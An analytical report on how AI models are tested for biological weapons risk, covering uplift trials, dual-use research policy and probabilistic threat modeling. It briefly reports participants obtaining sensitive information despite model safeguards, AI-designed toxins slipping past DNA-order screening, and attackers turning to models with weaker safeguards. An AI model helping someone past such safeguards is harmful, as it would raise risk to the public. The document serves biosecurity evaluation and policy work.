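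On the virology exam, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, novices without it scored 5.1 percent, and experts without it scored 22.2 percent. The comparison with experts needs care because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Novices with AI also often did worse than the models alone, so some must have rejected or spoiled correct answers.

One exception was a long virology design task in which the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that explained the method. The internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI is most useful for finding the right information, which the paper had already provided. If so, much of the uplift in other tasks may have come from finding and explaining existing knowledge. The result is tentative, because some models refused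 to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The sample was also narrower than the number of tasks suggests. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, while the other 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had already tested AI models, which might have made them better at using the models than an ordinary novice.

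### Which models the trials tested

| Study | Models | People in main comparison | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | 36, in 12 teams | Attack plan on paper | 3.30 out of 9 with AI, 3.52 without |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial | GPT-4 | 100 | Written threat-related tasks | Mild gain at most, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | 10 | Procedure with bacteria | 3 of 5 succeeded first time with AI, 1 of 5 without |
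| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent succeeded with AI, 6.6 percent without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 57 | Biology problems on screen | About 17 percent accuracy with AI, 5 percent without |

The results don't form a trend, because the tasks and participants differ as well as the models. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the estimates directly. They recommend that future trials separately measure how well participants find information, plan, solve problems and do physical work, and report results by level of expertise. For example, someone with a little university biology might gain more from AI than a complete novice, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers.

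Both 2026 papers tested models from 2025. Participants in the Cambridge trial got its newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, only in the final week. Models have improved since then. The best model in 2025 scored 43.8 percent on SecureBio's virology exam, and GPT-6 Astra scored 12 points higher. But the 2025 models already scored about twice as high as expert virologists, and access to them still didn't measurably raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

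Trials in which people do the lab work by hand may also miss the help AI can give by instructing robots. In three laboratory checks that Chan and colleagues describe, a 2025 OpenAI model wrote instructions that made a robot assemble DNA correctly. A person using such a robot would need less manual skill than the students in Cambridge did, but would need access to the equipment.

### How people summarized the numbers

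Mouton and colleagues stated their result more strongly in their key findings than in their conclusions. In the key findings, they write that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", meaning beyond what the models could usefully assist with. In the conclusions, they write that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The data came from 12 teams and support the second statement much better than the first, so someone who read only the key findings would be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

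The summary of the Cambridge trial has a similar problem. Hong and colleagues write that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. They saw no increase, but their interval includes a more than twofold increase. They are more careful later, when they warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio paper about when models should refuse biological questions, reports that that trial found no significant overall uplift. It adds that widespread failure in both groups weakened the test, and that the gains on intermediate steps suggest AI could help to some degree. Chan and colleagues report the same numbers but stress that physical work remains a substantial barrier. The two readings are compatible. More than nine in ten people failed with or without AI, which is good evidence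 that the work is hard for novices, but the trial measured the difference between the groups too poorly to show whether AI makes it easier.

Zhang and colleagues went furthest beyond their data. They write that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", although nobody in their study did laboratory work. They acknowledge that physical work remains an open question. Their summary also says that 89.6 percent of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which may include people who had trouble and didn't mention it.

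Some of the same people worked on more than one of these papers. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-wrote both the on-screen study and BioTIER, and he sat on the committee that decided which participants in the Cambridge trial had followed the rules. Staff from RAND, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run that trial, and Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center commented on the manuscript. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but two of them had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to, which protected the results themselves from anyone's expectations.

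AI developers have taken the cautious view in their risk ratings. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic put strong protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its High category. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but added precautions after the model reached an earlier warning threshold. These ratings are compatible with the Cambridge trial because the models are newer and a company that wants to rule out serious help has to consider the top of the trial's interval as well as the middle.

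The advice to governments has hardly varied with the results. Mouton and colleagues found no measurable effect and called for continued testing of new models, and other RAND researchers argued in 2025 that such assessments understate the risk. Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain benefit and recommended running new trials regularly and adapting policy to them. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit and wrote that developers and governments must either show that models don't make dangerous biology much easier or add much stronger safeguards before release. More testing is sensible when models change every few months, but none of the three papers specifies a result that would justify testing less.

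## Which concepts came over from biodefense and dual-use research policy?

Testing an AI system for biological danger requires first deciding which abilities would be dangerous. In 2025, specialists at the Johns Hopkins center and elsewhere proposed a set of such abilities for AI models trained on biological data. They took it largely from federal rules on laboratory research, which go back to a 2004 list of seven kinds of worrying experiment. Other concepts in AI biorisk evaluation have looser links to biodefense, and some may resemble biodefense concepts without having come from them.

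### Seven kinds of experiment

The list comes from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee studied dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could also misuse. It worried about the theft of dangerous organisms and about results and methods that could help someone make new ones. Existing rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and the surrounding area from accidents but did not deal with misuse. The committee also expected the new money from the biodefense boom to pay for "precisely the sort of research" that raised the hardest dual-use questions.

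The committee wanted experts to review seven kinds of experiment: those that would enable a pathogen to defeat a vaccine, resist treatment, cause worse disease, spread more easily, infect different hosts, escape detection, or be used as a weapon. It did not propose banning them. Local committees that already checked genetic engineering experiments would review each proposal first and pass the difficult ones to a national committee.

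The committee deliberately kept the list short. It included only microbes and their products and tried to leave out improbable scenarios, although it expected that later reviewers would have to add more threats. From the start, then, it chose dangers for their plausibility as well as their severity.

The committee also asked for a national advisory board, and the government set one up, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The agenda for the board's first working day included a talk on the list of "Experiments of Concern" in the session on how to identify dual-use research (NSABB, 2005).

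### The case against lists of pathogens

The United States already had another kind of list, of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A 1996 law required the health department to regulate their transfer, and after 2001 Congress added security rules and background checks. A second committee criticized this approach in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), known as the Lemon-Relman report. David Relman, who co-chaired the committee, later worked in the Biden White House.

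The committee argued that biotechnology was changing so fast that a list of future threats would stay useful for only months. The select agents list also left out synthetic organisms and many biologically active molecules. The list could even make people less safe if they stopped watching for threats that weren't on it. The committee wanted officials to consider which properties make an agent dangerous and how new technology could change them.

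But the committee still saw a use for lists. It accepted that anyone with limited resources has to set priorities, which "requires the development of a 'list'", and suggested keeping several lists for different purposes. It also expected most of the listed agents, such as smallpox, to remain a threat.

### Two decades of federal rules

The government adopted the list of experiments but took much longer to give up the list of pathogens. Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious public harm. The government issued its first policy on such research on March 29, 2012, according to HHS, the federal health department. Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), agencies reviewed a project if it involved at least one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and could have one of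 seven effects. A project that made an unlisted virus more contagious fell outside this policy, however dangerous the result.

The seven effects in the 2012 policy differed slightly from the 2004 committee's seven. Officials combined drug resistance with escape from detection. They also grouped stability in the environment, which the committee had counted as part of making a weapon, with ease of spread. The two new effects were making a population more vulnerable to an agent and bringing back an extinct agent. The policy's definition of dual-use research of concern came from the advisory board's, so the link between the 2004 committee and the 2012 rules is well documented.

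In May 2024 the U.S. government published the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which was due to take effect a year later. It divided research into two categories. Category 1 still required a listed agent as well as a worrying outcome, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and had the highest priority, whichever pathogen the researchers started with. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners saw the policy, write that the government quickly rescinded it.

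Twenty years after the Lemon-Relman report, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dropped the list of agents, replacing what it calls a list-based approach with a risk-based one. The administration released it on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven ways closely follow the 2012 wording, but categories that once prompted further review are now grounds for refusing funding.

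The ban does not cover most AI research. Scientists may use federal money to build computer models of biology and to design new biological agents digitally, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has labeled a concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make such a design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. AI evaluators can use the categories in the research rules, but the rules don't require anyone to test a model.

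### From experiments to AI capabilities

The Johns Hopkins paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), is the clearest case of borrowing. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write that past work on dual-use research offers a "ready parallel" for AI. Five of the eight authors worked at the Johns Hopkins center, including its director, Thomas Inglesby. For each outcome singled out in the 2024 policy, the paper lists the AI capabilities of concern that could help bring it about. Researchers had so far fully demonstrated only one of the examples.

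One concept that carried over is host range, meaning the species a pathogen can infect, which matters because many human epidemics began with an animal disease. The 2004 committee wanted experts to review experiments that would change it, and the category has been in federal policy since 2012. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* lists it among the Category 1 outcomes of the 2024 policy. In the Pannu and colleagues table, it becomes the ability to design genetic changes that would widen a pathogen's host range or let an animal disease infect people.

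| Year | Source | What the host-range category covers | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | National Academies | Experiments with any microbe | Expert review (proposed) |
| 2012 | U.S. Government | Experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins | Federal review and, where needed, a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2024 | University of California, on federal policy | Experiments with a longer list of agents | Federal review |
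| 2025 | Pannu and colleagues | AI models that can design the change | Testing before release (proposed) |
| 2026 | U.S. Government | Experiments with any agent, if the harm could be serious | No federal funding |

AI assessment uses the dual-use category for a different task. A committee reviewing an experiment knows who will do it, why and where, and can ask for changes. Someone testing an AI model has to consider everyone who might use it. The model may also replace some of the experiments that committees were reviewing. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, researchers once needed animal experiments to learn which hosts a virus could infect, but AI models can increasingly predict this.

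People also carried the ideas over. To show that experts had long seen the faults of pathogen lists, Pannu and colleagues cite a 2022 article that three of them wrote with Relman and two others. They also cite the 2006 report. These citations make the inheritance easy to document, but they also mean that Pannu and colleagues are partly citing themselves as the experts.

No comparable record shows that AI developers took their tests from this table. OpenAI's and Anthropic's top levels both concern help with new biological threats, which is consistent with the table, but the companies could have developed that concern without it.

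### Which tests should come first?

Pannu and colleagues dropped the names of pathogens for much the same reasons as the 2006 committee. They add that modern biotechnology often moves parts of one organism into another, so the name of the whole organism may be a poor guide to the danger. They concede that lists give clear, easy-to-follow rules and still help control access to organisms, for example through export controls.

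The argument against relying on pathogen lists is strongest for AI models that could design something new, because no list can include a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker for chatbots, because a novice who wants to copy a known pathogen has to choose one, and the difficulty depends heavily on the choice. OpenAI's private threat scenarios for GPT-6 Astra each name a pathogen, which makes sense for that kind of attacker.

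The Hopkins paper keeps the 2024 policy's emphasis on pandemics. It recommends that evaluators test first for abilities that could help create a pathogen that spreads among people, animals or plants. A toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can harm only those exposed to it, but if each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. The paper also notes that nobody can test a model for every possible accident or crime.

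The Hopkins authors concede that this order "differs from traditional biosafety practices", which give more attention to common, less serious risks. A laboratory safety officer, for example, spends more time on needle injuries and spills than on pandemics. They justify the change by the size of the possible harm and the cost of testing. They don't estimate how likely a pandemic of this kind is, so their order is close to worst-case ranking, at least for deciding what to test first. Worst-case ranking is easier to defend for scheduling tests than for allocating a whole budget, because a test that finds nothing can still be reassuring.

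Oddly, the rule also leaves host range without its own line in Category 2, the category they would test first. An ability to help an animal virus spread between people would presumably count there under transmissibility, but evaluators would have to work that out themselves because it isn't in the table.

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins center turned the priority into advice for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. She wants it to choose the worst outcomes first, then the AI capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. She warns against running dozens of expensive evaluations, as she says the leading companies already do, because they would be hard to fund and could draw attention to smaller risks.

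Biosecurity experts at Gryphon's 2023 workshops for Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite approach and drawn up a broad list of harms. Both groups had long experience in biosecurity, but they had different ideas of what to test.

The guide also shows that the center has done some testing. It says Jassi Pannu, the paper's lead author, provided the safety evaluation for Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. According to Pannu and colleagues, reusing an existing scientific benchmark took far fewer resources than designing new tests, but limited the evaluation to what the benchmark already measured.

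### One category for four kinds of weapon

Policymakers and AI developers often group biological risk with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the term CBRN, which militaries and emergency planners used long before chatbots existed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use CBRN weapons, and Pannu and colleagues quote an OpenAI threshold for help with "a known CBRN threat". The term certainly came from security policy, but it is less clear who brought it to AI. RAND staff helped draft the order, but they may not have chosen this wording, and officials and companies could easily have known the term already.

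The CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category groups dangers by weapon, so it starts with an attacker, whereas dual-use research policy starts with the harm an experiment could cause, by accident or on purpose. This difference affects what evaluators measure. Pannu and colleagues criticize an early Anthropic threshold for focusing on weapons development rather than specific capabilities. They describe the threshold as a 25 percent gain in accuracy over using Google alone on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons. Someone could answer such questions correctly without being able to design anything, and a model that designs proteins might be unable to process written questions.

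The four kinds of weapon also have little in common technically. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material that governments can guard, while some pathogens occur in nature and can multiply. AI developers have begun to treat the four separately. Anthropic now uses the levels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons only, and OpenAI focuses its tests on biology.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

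In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. There are four biosafety levels, each with stricter requirements for laboratory equipment and working practices, and laboratories handle the most dangerous pathogens only at level 4. Anthropic similarly promised stronger protections as its models became more dangerous.

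This borrowing is documented, but it came from biosafety rather than biodefense. The U.S. Government defines biosafety as reducing unintentional exposure or release, and uses "biosecurity" for protection against theft and deliberate misuse. Anthropic therefore took a system designed to prevent accidents and applied it largely to theft and misuse. AI developers also lack the kind of evidence that helps a laboratory choose its precautions. Microbiologists may have decades of records on how a pathogen infects people, while a developer has to measure a new model's abilities in a few weeks.

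Anthropic first used its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) reports that the company said it "can't rule out" that the model would help a novice make a weapon. Laboratories also take extra care with an organism they don't yet understand, but this resemblance is weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed the idea from them, since caution under uncertainty is common in many fields.

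The analogy with laboratory biosafety levels plays a smaller part in Anthropic's recent decisions about biology. An AI Safety Level described a whole model and the protections it needed, whereas CB-1 and CB-2 describe one kind of danger. CB-1 means the model could help with known weapons, and CB-2 means it could help with new ones. Anthropic still matches its protections to the danger, as a laboratory does, but the labels now resemble a threat model more than laboratory rules.

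### Withholding the details

Developers often keep their biological tests secret because the questions or answers could help an attacker. They call such material an information hazard. The term came from outside biodefense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in 2011 for true information that could cause harm if it spread, and people in biosecurity soon adopted it. Pannu and colleagues cite a 2019 article on information hazards in biotechnology that Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins center co-wrote.

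The practice behind the phrase is older. The 2004 National Academies committee wanted scientists and journals to review papers for security risks themselves, without a formal government system. It worried that vague official categories would deter researchers from useful biodefense work, and it noted that leaving out methods would stop other scientists from challenging a result. By 2012 the U.S. Government allowed funding agencies to classify research or ask authors to remove details from a paper. The 2026 policy includes information hazards among the serious harms that reviewers must consider.

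Biosecurity experts have also argued strongly for openness. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee thought that restricting information would generally do little to stop attackers and would leave society less able to protect itself. Its example was the 2003 epidemic of SARS, then a new respiratory disease. Laboratories isolated the virus, sequenced its genome and posted the sequence online within six weeks, so scientists around the world could start on tests and treatments at once. AI developers who invoke information hazards have adopted the argument for restriction without this argument for openness.

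Pannu and colleagues report that some AI companies cited information hazards as their reason for not publishing evaluations. Developers also have a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to biodefense. If test questions appear online, a later model may learn the answers during training, and its score will no longer measure what it can do.

Keeping a test secret also hides its faults. If a journal removes a method from a paper, other scientists still have the results and a named author to question. But outsiders who can't see a developer's test can't tell whether the questions were too easy or had little to do with an attack. Pannu and colleagues propose a secure system through which developers could share tests with one another and with governments. More experts could then look for mistakes without the questions being published, though the public would still have to trust the people with access.

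### Natural and deliberate outbreaks

Many biodefense specialists hold the all-hazards view, which is that governments should prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together because all three require doctors, laboratories and vaccines. Margaret Hamburg ran NTI's biological program on that basis, and the 2006 committee likewise recommended stronger public health services as part of the defense against attack. Government spending also fits this view, since most civilian biodefense funding went to programs with other uses.

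Nabi, a physician, argues that AI has made this approach outdated. He accepts that it was right for the threats of its time, when natural and engineered pathogens faced similar biological limits. He writes that attackers could now use AI to design agents that avoid detection and defeat stockpiled drugs. He objects that the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy sets targets for vaccines and diagnostic tests but does not discuss how to identify an attacker. A government needs to do this to deter the next attack, though not to respond to a natural outbreak.

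Nabi makes a good case on prevention. Natural outbreaks don't start with an order to a DNA company, so only a program aimed at deliberate attacks would screen such orders. He describes a study in which AI-designed versions of known toxins got past several companies' screening software. Better software later caught 97 percent of them, so screeners could close much of the gap.

The case is weaker on response, because a pathogen designed to evade genetic surveillance would still make people ill, and hospitals can notice an unusual outbreak before anyone has identified the cause, as they did with SARS. Nabi also writes that the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon "has collapsed" as a barrier, yet he reports a National Academies finding from March 2025 that AI systems could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. Most novices in the Cambridge trial failed even with AI,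 which also suggests that some of the barrier remained in mid-2025.

The all-hazards view seems to have had little direct influence on AI biorisk evaluation. Developers' threat models usually begin with a person who intends harm. Pannu and colleagues consider accidents and misuse together, which resembles the all-hazards approach, but they trace the idea to the rules on risky research. Although they and Nabi start from different points, both recommend testing powerful biological AI models before release.

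## How were rare attacks given probabilities then, and how is it done now?

Evaluators can use a list of dangerous capabilities to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely an attack is or how much AI changes that likelihood. Biodefense planners had the same difficulty in the 2000s. Some acted out scenarios, and others broke an attack into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Many relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgments from specialists where data are scarce. People who assess AI use versions of all these methods today.

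### Dark Winter's rate of spread

In June 2001, former officials gathered at Andrews Air Force Base for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a co-founder of NTI, played the president. The designers, who included Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center, gave the players no estimate of how likely such an attack was, because the script began with the attack.

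The most important number was the rate of spread, and the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Starting from 3,000 infections, three more rounds at that rate produce 3 million cases in the last round, the worst case the players saw. At three infections per person, the last round would have had 81,000 cases, and at two, 24,000.

The designers defended their figure of ten new infections per case by citing European outbreaks, mostly in winter, that began when travelers brought smallpox back. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed past outbreaks the same year and put the average below two. Smallpox could spread fast before doctors recognized it and much more slowly once they isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. Ten is therefore defensible for the first round of infections but hard to defend for three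 rounds in a row unless nearly every control measure fails.

An exercise like this can show officials that they lack vaccine or don't know who has the authority to close a highway. It can't show them how much to spend on smallpox compared with other dangers. But if Dark Winter influenced the vaccine stockpile as much as the Hopkins center claims, a disputed assumption in a fictional scenario contributed to a large purchase.

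The center later ran Clade X in 2018, about an engineered virus, and Event 201 in 2019, about a natural coronavirus. The closest equivalent in AI assessment is RAND and Gryphon's attack-planning experiment, except that its teams wrote their own plans. A National Academies committee had recommended a similar approach in 2008, suggesting that people play the terrorists freely. Its report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, noted that in the government's most comprehensive terrorism exercise, defenders responded to attacks scripted in advance. It also warned that role-play reveals weaknesses without showing which defense is worth the money.

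### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

That committee was reviewing the most ambitious attempt to quantify the risk of bioterrorism, which the Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The department used an event tree, a method that engineers had developed to study accidents at nuclear reactors. An analyst lays out an attack as a series of stages, each with several possible outcomes, and gives every outcome a probability. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that scenario, and multiplies that chance by the deaths the scenario would cause. Adding up the results for all the paths gives the expected harm.

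The department's tree had 17 stages and covered 28 biological agents, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Twelve stages were choices by the terrorists, and five were chances for the government to stop or detect the attack. The tree for a single agent had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. Specialists supplied a range for each probability instead of a single number, and a computer drew values from those ranges 500 times for each agent to produce an average and a spread of expected deaths.

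The department then divided all the results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, but did not report the constant. A reader could learn that one agent accounted for, say, 30 percent of the risk, but not whether the total was 3 deaths a year or 30,000. The committee thought this step "irreparably" damaged the results for use in decisions. It guessed that the department had meant to make the estimates seem less stark.

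The committee also criticized the assessment's treatment of smallpox. The department had modeled every possible route of transmission from a single infected person, although nobody knew the transmission rates well. The committee called the resulting detail and precision "illusory". Dark Winter's designers had at least used one visible number that critics could challenge.

### Can a probability describe a terrorist's choice?

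The committee's main objection was that the tree treated a terrorist's decisions as random events. A terrorist may switch targets after seeing which one the government has protected, whereas strengthening one reactor valve doesn't make the valve next to it more likely to fail.

Fixed attack probabilities can make a defense look far better than it is, because terrorists may respond by changing targets. Suppose terrorists choose target A 70 percent of the time and target B 30 percent of the time, and an attack would kill 1,000 people at A or 800 at B. Expected deaths are 940 per attack. The government then protects A so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 310. But terrorists who notice the protection and want to kill as many people as possible will all choose B, where each attack kills 800.

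The committee proposed models in which attackers observe the defenses and then choose the attack with the highest expected damage. It wanted the analysis to produce the probabilities of terrorist decisions instead of using them as inputs. It also advised the government not to base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

The Department of Homeland Security responded to a draft of the committee's report in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). Officials said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a meeting that analysts could do this. Officials also argued that the proposed models amounted to "worst-case based planning", because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will kill the most people. They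 said that even the government's own experts couldn't always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modeling. A realistic model, they argued, would need information about what terrorists *believe* an attack would do, which nobody had.

Each side found a weakness in the other's method. A good analyst can consider an attacker's aims when giving a probability, but that probability will be out of date as soon as the defenses change. Models in which the attacker always maximizes deaths are also unrealistic. Whoever mailed the anthrax letters in 2001 wrote warnings in them, which gave the people who opened them a reason to seek treatment. The committee's models are most useful for testing whether a defense would still work against a clever opponent, and least useful for estimating how often attacks will happen.

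### An invented attack in five steps

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a group has a 0.3 chance of completing each. All the numbers here are invented. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If AI raises the chance at two of the steps to 0.5, the overall chance rises to about 0.0068, which is 2.8 times as high.

Experts could easily disagree by more than that. If one gives every step a 0.2 chance and another gives it 0.4, their overall answers differ 32-fold, although neither would find the other's estimate for a single step absurd. Disagreement about the baseline probability can therefore far exceed the effect of AI. The ratio of 2.8 is more robust because it depends only on the two steps that changed, but estimating expected deaths requires the baseline as well.

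The other weak assumption is that the steps are independent. Suppose that 5 percent of groups are very capable and have a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each step, while the rest have a 0.274 chance. The average for each step is still 0.3, but the overall chance is now about 0.018, seven times the figure under independence, because the few capable groups account for nearly all the successes.

Multiplying the average chances for each step can also overstate the overall chance. Suppose half the groups are good at science and bad at operations, with a 0.5 chance of success at two scientific steps and 0.1 at two operational ones, and the other half have the opposite strengths. Every group has a 0.3 chance at the fifth step. The average for each step is again 0.3, but the overall chance is less than a third of the figure obtained by multiplying the averages. The two low-scoring RAND teams that had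 operational experience but little knowledge of biology were a little like the groups in the second half.

| Invented assumption | Chance of completing all five steps | Compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step 0.3, independent | 0.0024 | 1 |
| AI raises two steps to 0.5 | 0.0068 | 2.8 |
| Every step 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.13 |
| Every step 0.4 | 0.0102 | 4.2 |
| 5 percent of groups very capable | 0.018 | 7.3 |
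| Each group strong at some steps and weak at others | 0.0008 | 0.3 |

The mix of groups also changes how much AI appears to matter. If AI raises the chance of success at two steps to 0.5 for the less capable 95 percent and does nothing for the capable groups, the overall chance rises by only about 19 percent, whereas it almost triples in the simple version. Novices in an uplift trial could show the same improvement in both cases, even though the danger to the public would be very different.

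### Step-by-step models of AI risk

Some researchers now apply this arithmetic to AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define the risk as attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. They divide a biological attack into six stages. Their categories of attacker come partly from Gryphon and NTI, so this AI risk model has a documented link to biodefense specialists.

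The formula used by Anterola and colleagues avoids the independence error. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer if each one applies only to groups that have completed the earlier stages. In the invented example where 5 percent of groups are capable, the correct probabilities would be about 0.30, 0.34, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.69, because capable groups make up a growing share of those that remain. An expert asked about the last stage has to picture those remaining groups. An expert who pictures an ordinary group instead will give a figure much closer to 0.3, and the model's result will be wrong even though its formula is right.

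They also allow for alternative routes through a stage. If a group has the time and money to try two independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, its chance of getting through is 0.51. If it can try only one, its chance is 0.3. Anterola and colleagues leave open to what extent such alternatives exist, and they give no overall figure for biological risk.

One proposed threshold, which developers could share, would apply when AI raised an attacker's chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would have to come from the stages of an attack limited by physical work or tacit knowledge, since AI already helps a great deal with finding information. Experts have not yet supplied estimates for those stages, so nobody can apply the threshold yet.

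The 2008 criticism also applies here, because the number of attempts may not stay fixed if AI makes success more likely. Groups that had dismissed biology might reconsider. If the chance of success rose by a factor of 2.8 and the number of attempts doubled, the expected harm would rise by a factor of 5.6. A determined attacker who is blocked by one AI model's safeguards can also look for a model with weaker ones, just as an attacker can switch away from a protected target.

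Anterola and colleagues build on work by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to measure and manage AI risks. SaferAI's approach, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with a baseline risk without AI. Experts then estimate how an AI model with a particular benchmark score would change each part of the attack. They use the Delphi method, in which panel members answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. A computer combines the estimates by drawing from them many times, much as Homeland Security's did in 2006.

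SaferAI first applied the method to hacking, not biology. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), its researchers ran one Delphi process with people and another with language models simulating experts. They linked the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected probabilities in which the result of one step can affect the next. Simulated experts are cheap and can provide many more estimates than a human panel. But models trained on much of the same published writing probably share its mistakes, so ten simulated experts provide much less information than ten people who reason independently.

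Researchers can also reuse estimates for attacks they don't fit. For one hacking scenario, Anterola and colleagues borrowed step-by-step estimates that SaferAI's experts had made for a different kind of attack. Varying two of the borrowed numbers moved the estimated chance of success from about 0.05 to about 0.12. Anterola and colleagues disclose the borrowing and call the result a placeholder. At least in hacking, researchers can replace such placeholders with data from breach reports and realistic test networks. For biology, SaferAI is still working on the risk modeling it leads in a research consortium set up to support the European Union's AI law.

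### Asking the experts, from 2005 to 2025

Specialists estimated the probability of biological attacks long before they were asked about AI. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who had worked with Nunn on securing Soviet weapons, polled 85 experts about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Their estimates of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths in the next ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 20 percent and an average of 32.6 percent.

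Lugar and his staff had picked people they knew, and he said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found 119 documents that cited it, and 105 of them used its numbers with little or no questioning of how he had obtained them. The three researchers also noticed a suspicious cluster of answers between 50 and 59 percent. That range held about 12 percent of the answers to all the questions about attacks, compared with about 4 percent in the range on either side. Many respondents had probably answered 50, which can mean "as likely as not" but can also mean "I have no idea".

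A decade later, Boddie, Watson and colleagues published a more careful survey in *Science*, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). They wanted to know how likely an attack was before judging the security risks of biological research. Their 59 experts, from fields including biology, public health, biodefense and counterterrorism, answered anonymously in two Delphi rounds. Boddie explains in *Assessing the Biological Threat* that this design was meant to avoid groupthink. The experts estimated the chance of a large-scale attack, one affecting at least 100 people, within ten years. Even after they had seen one another's answers, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 percent, with an average of 57.5. Those with a background in biology gave lower estimates.

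The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the largest survey on AI biorisk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent for 2028, and at 1.5 percent if AI had matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology exam by early 2026.

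| Survey | Experts | Event | Period | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lugar, 2005 | 85 | Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | Ten years | Median 20 percent, average 32.6 percent |
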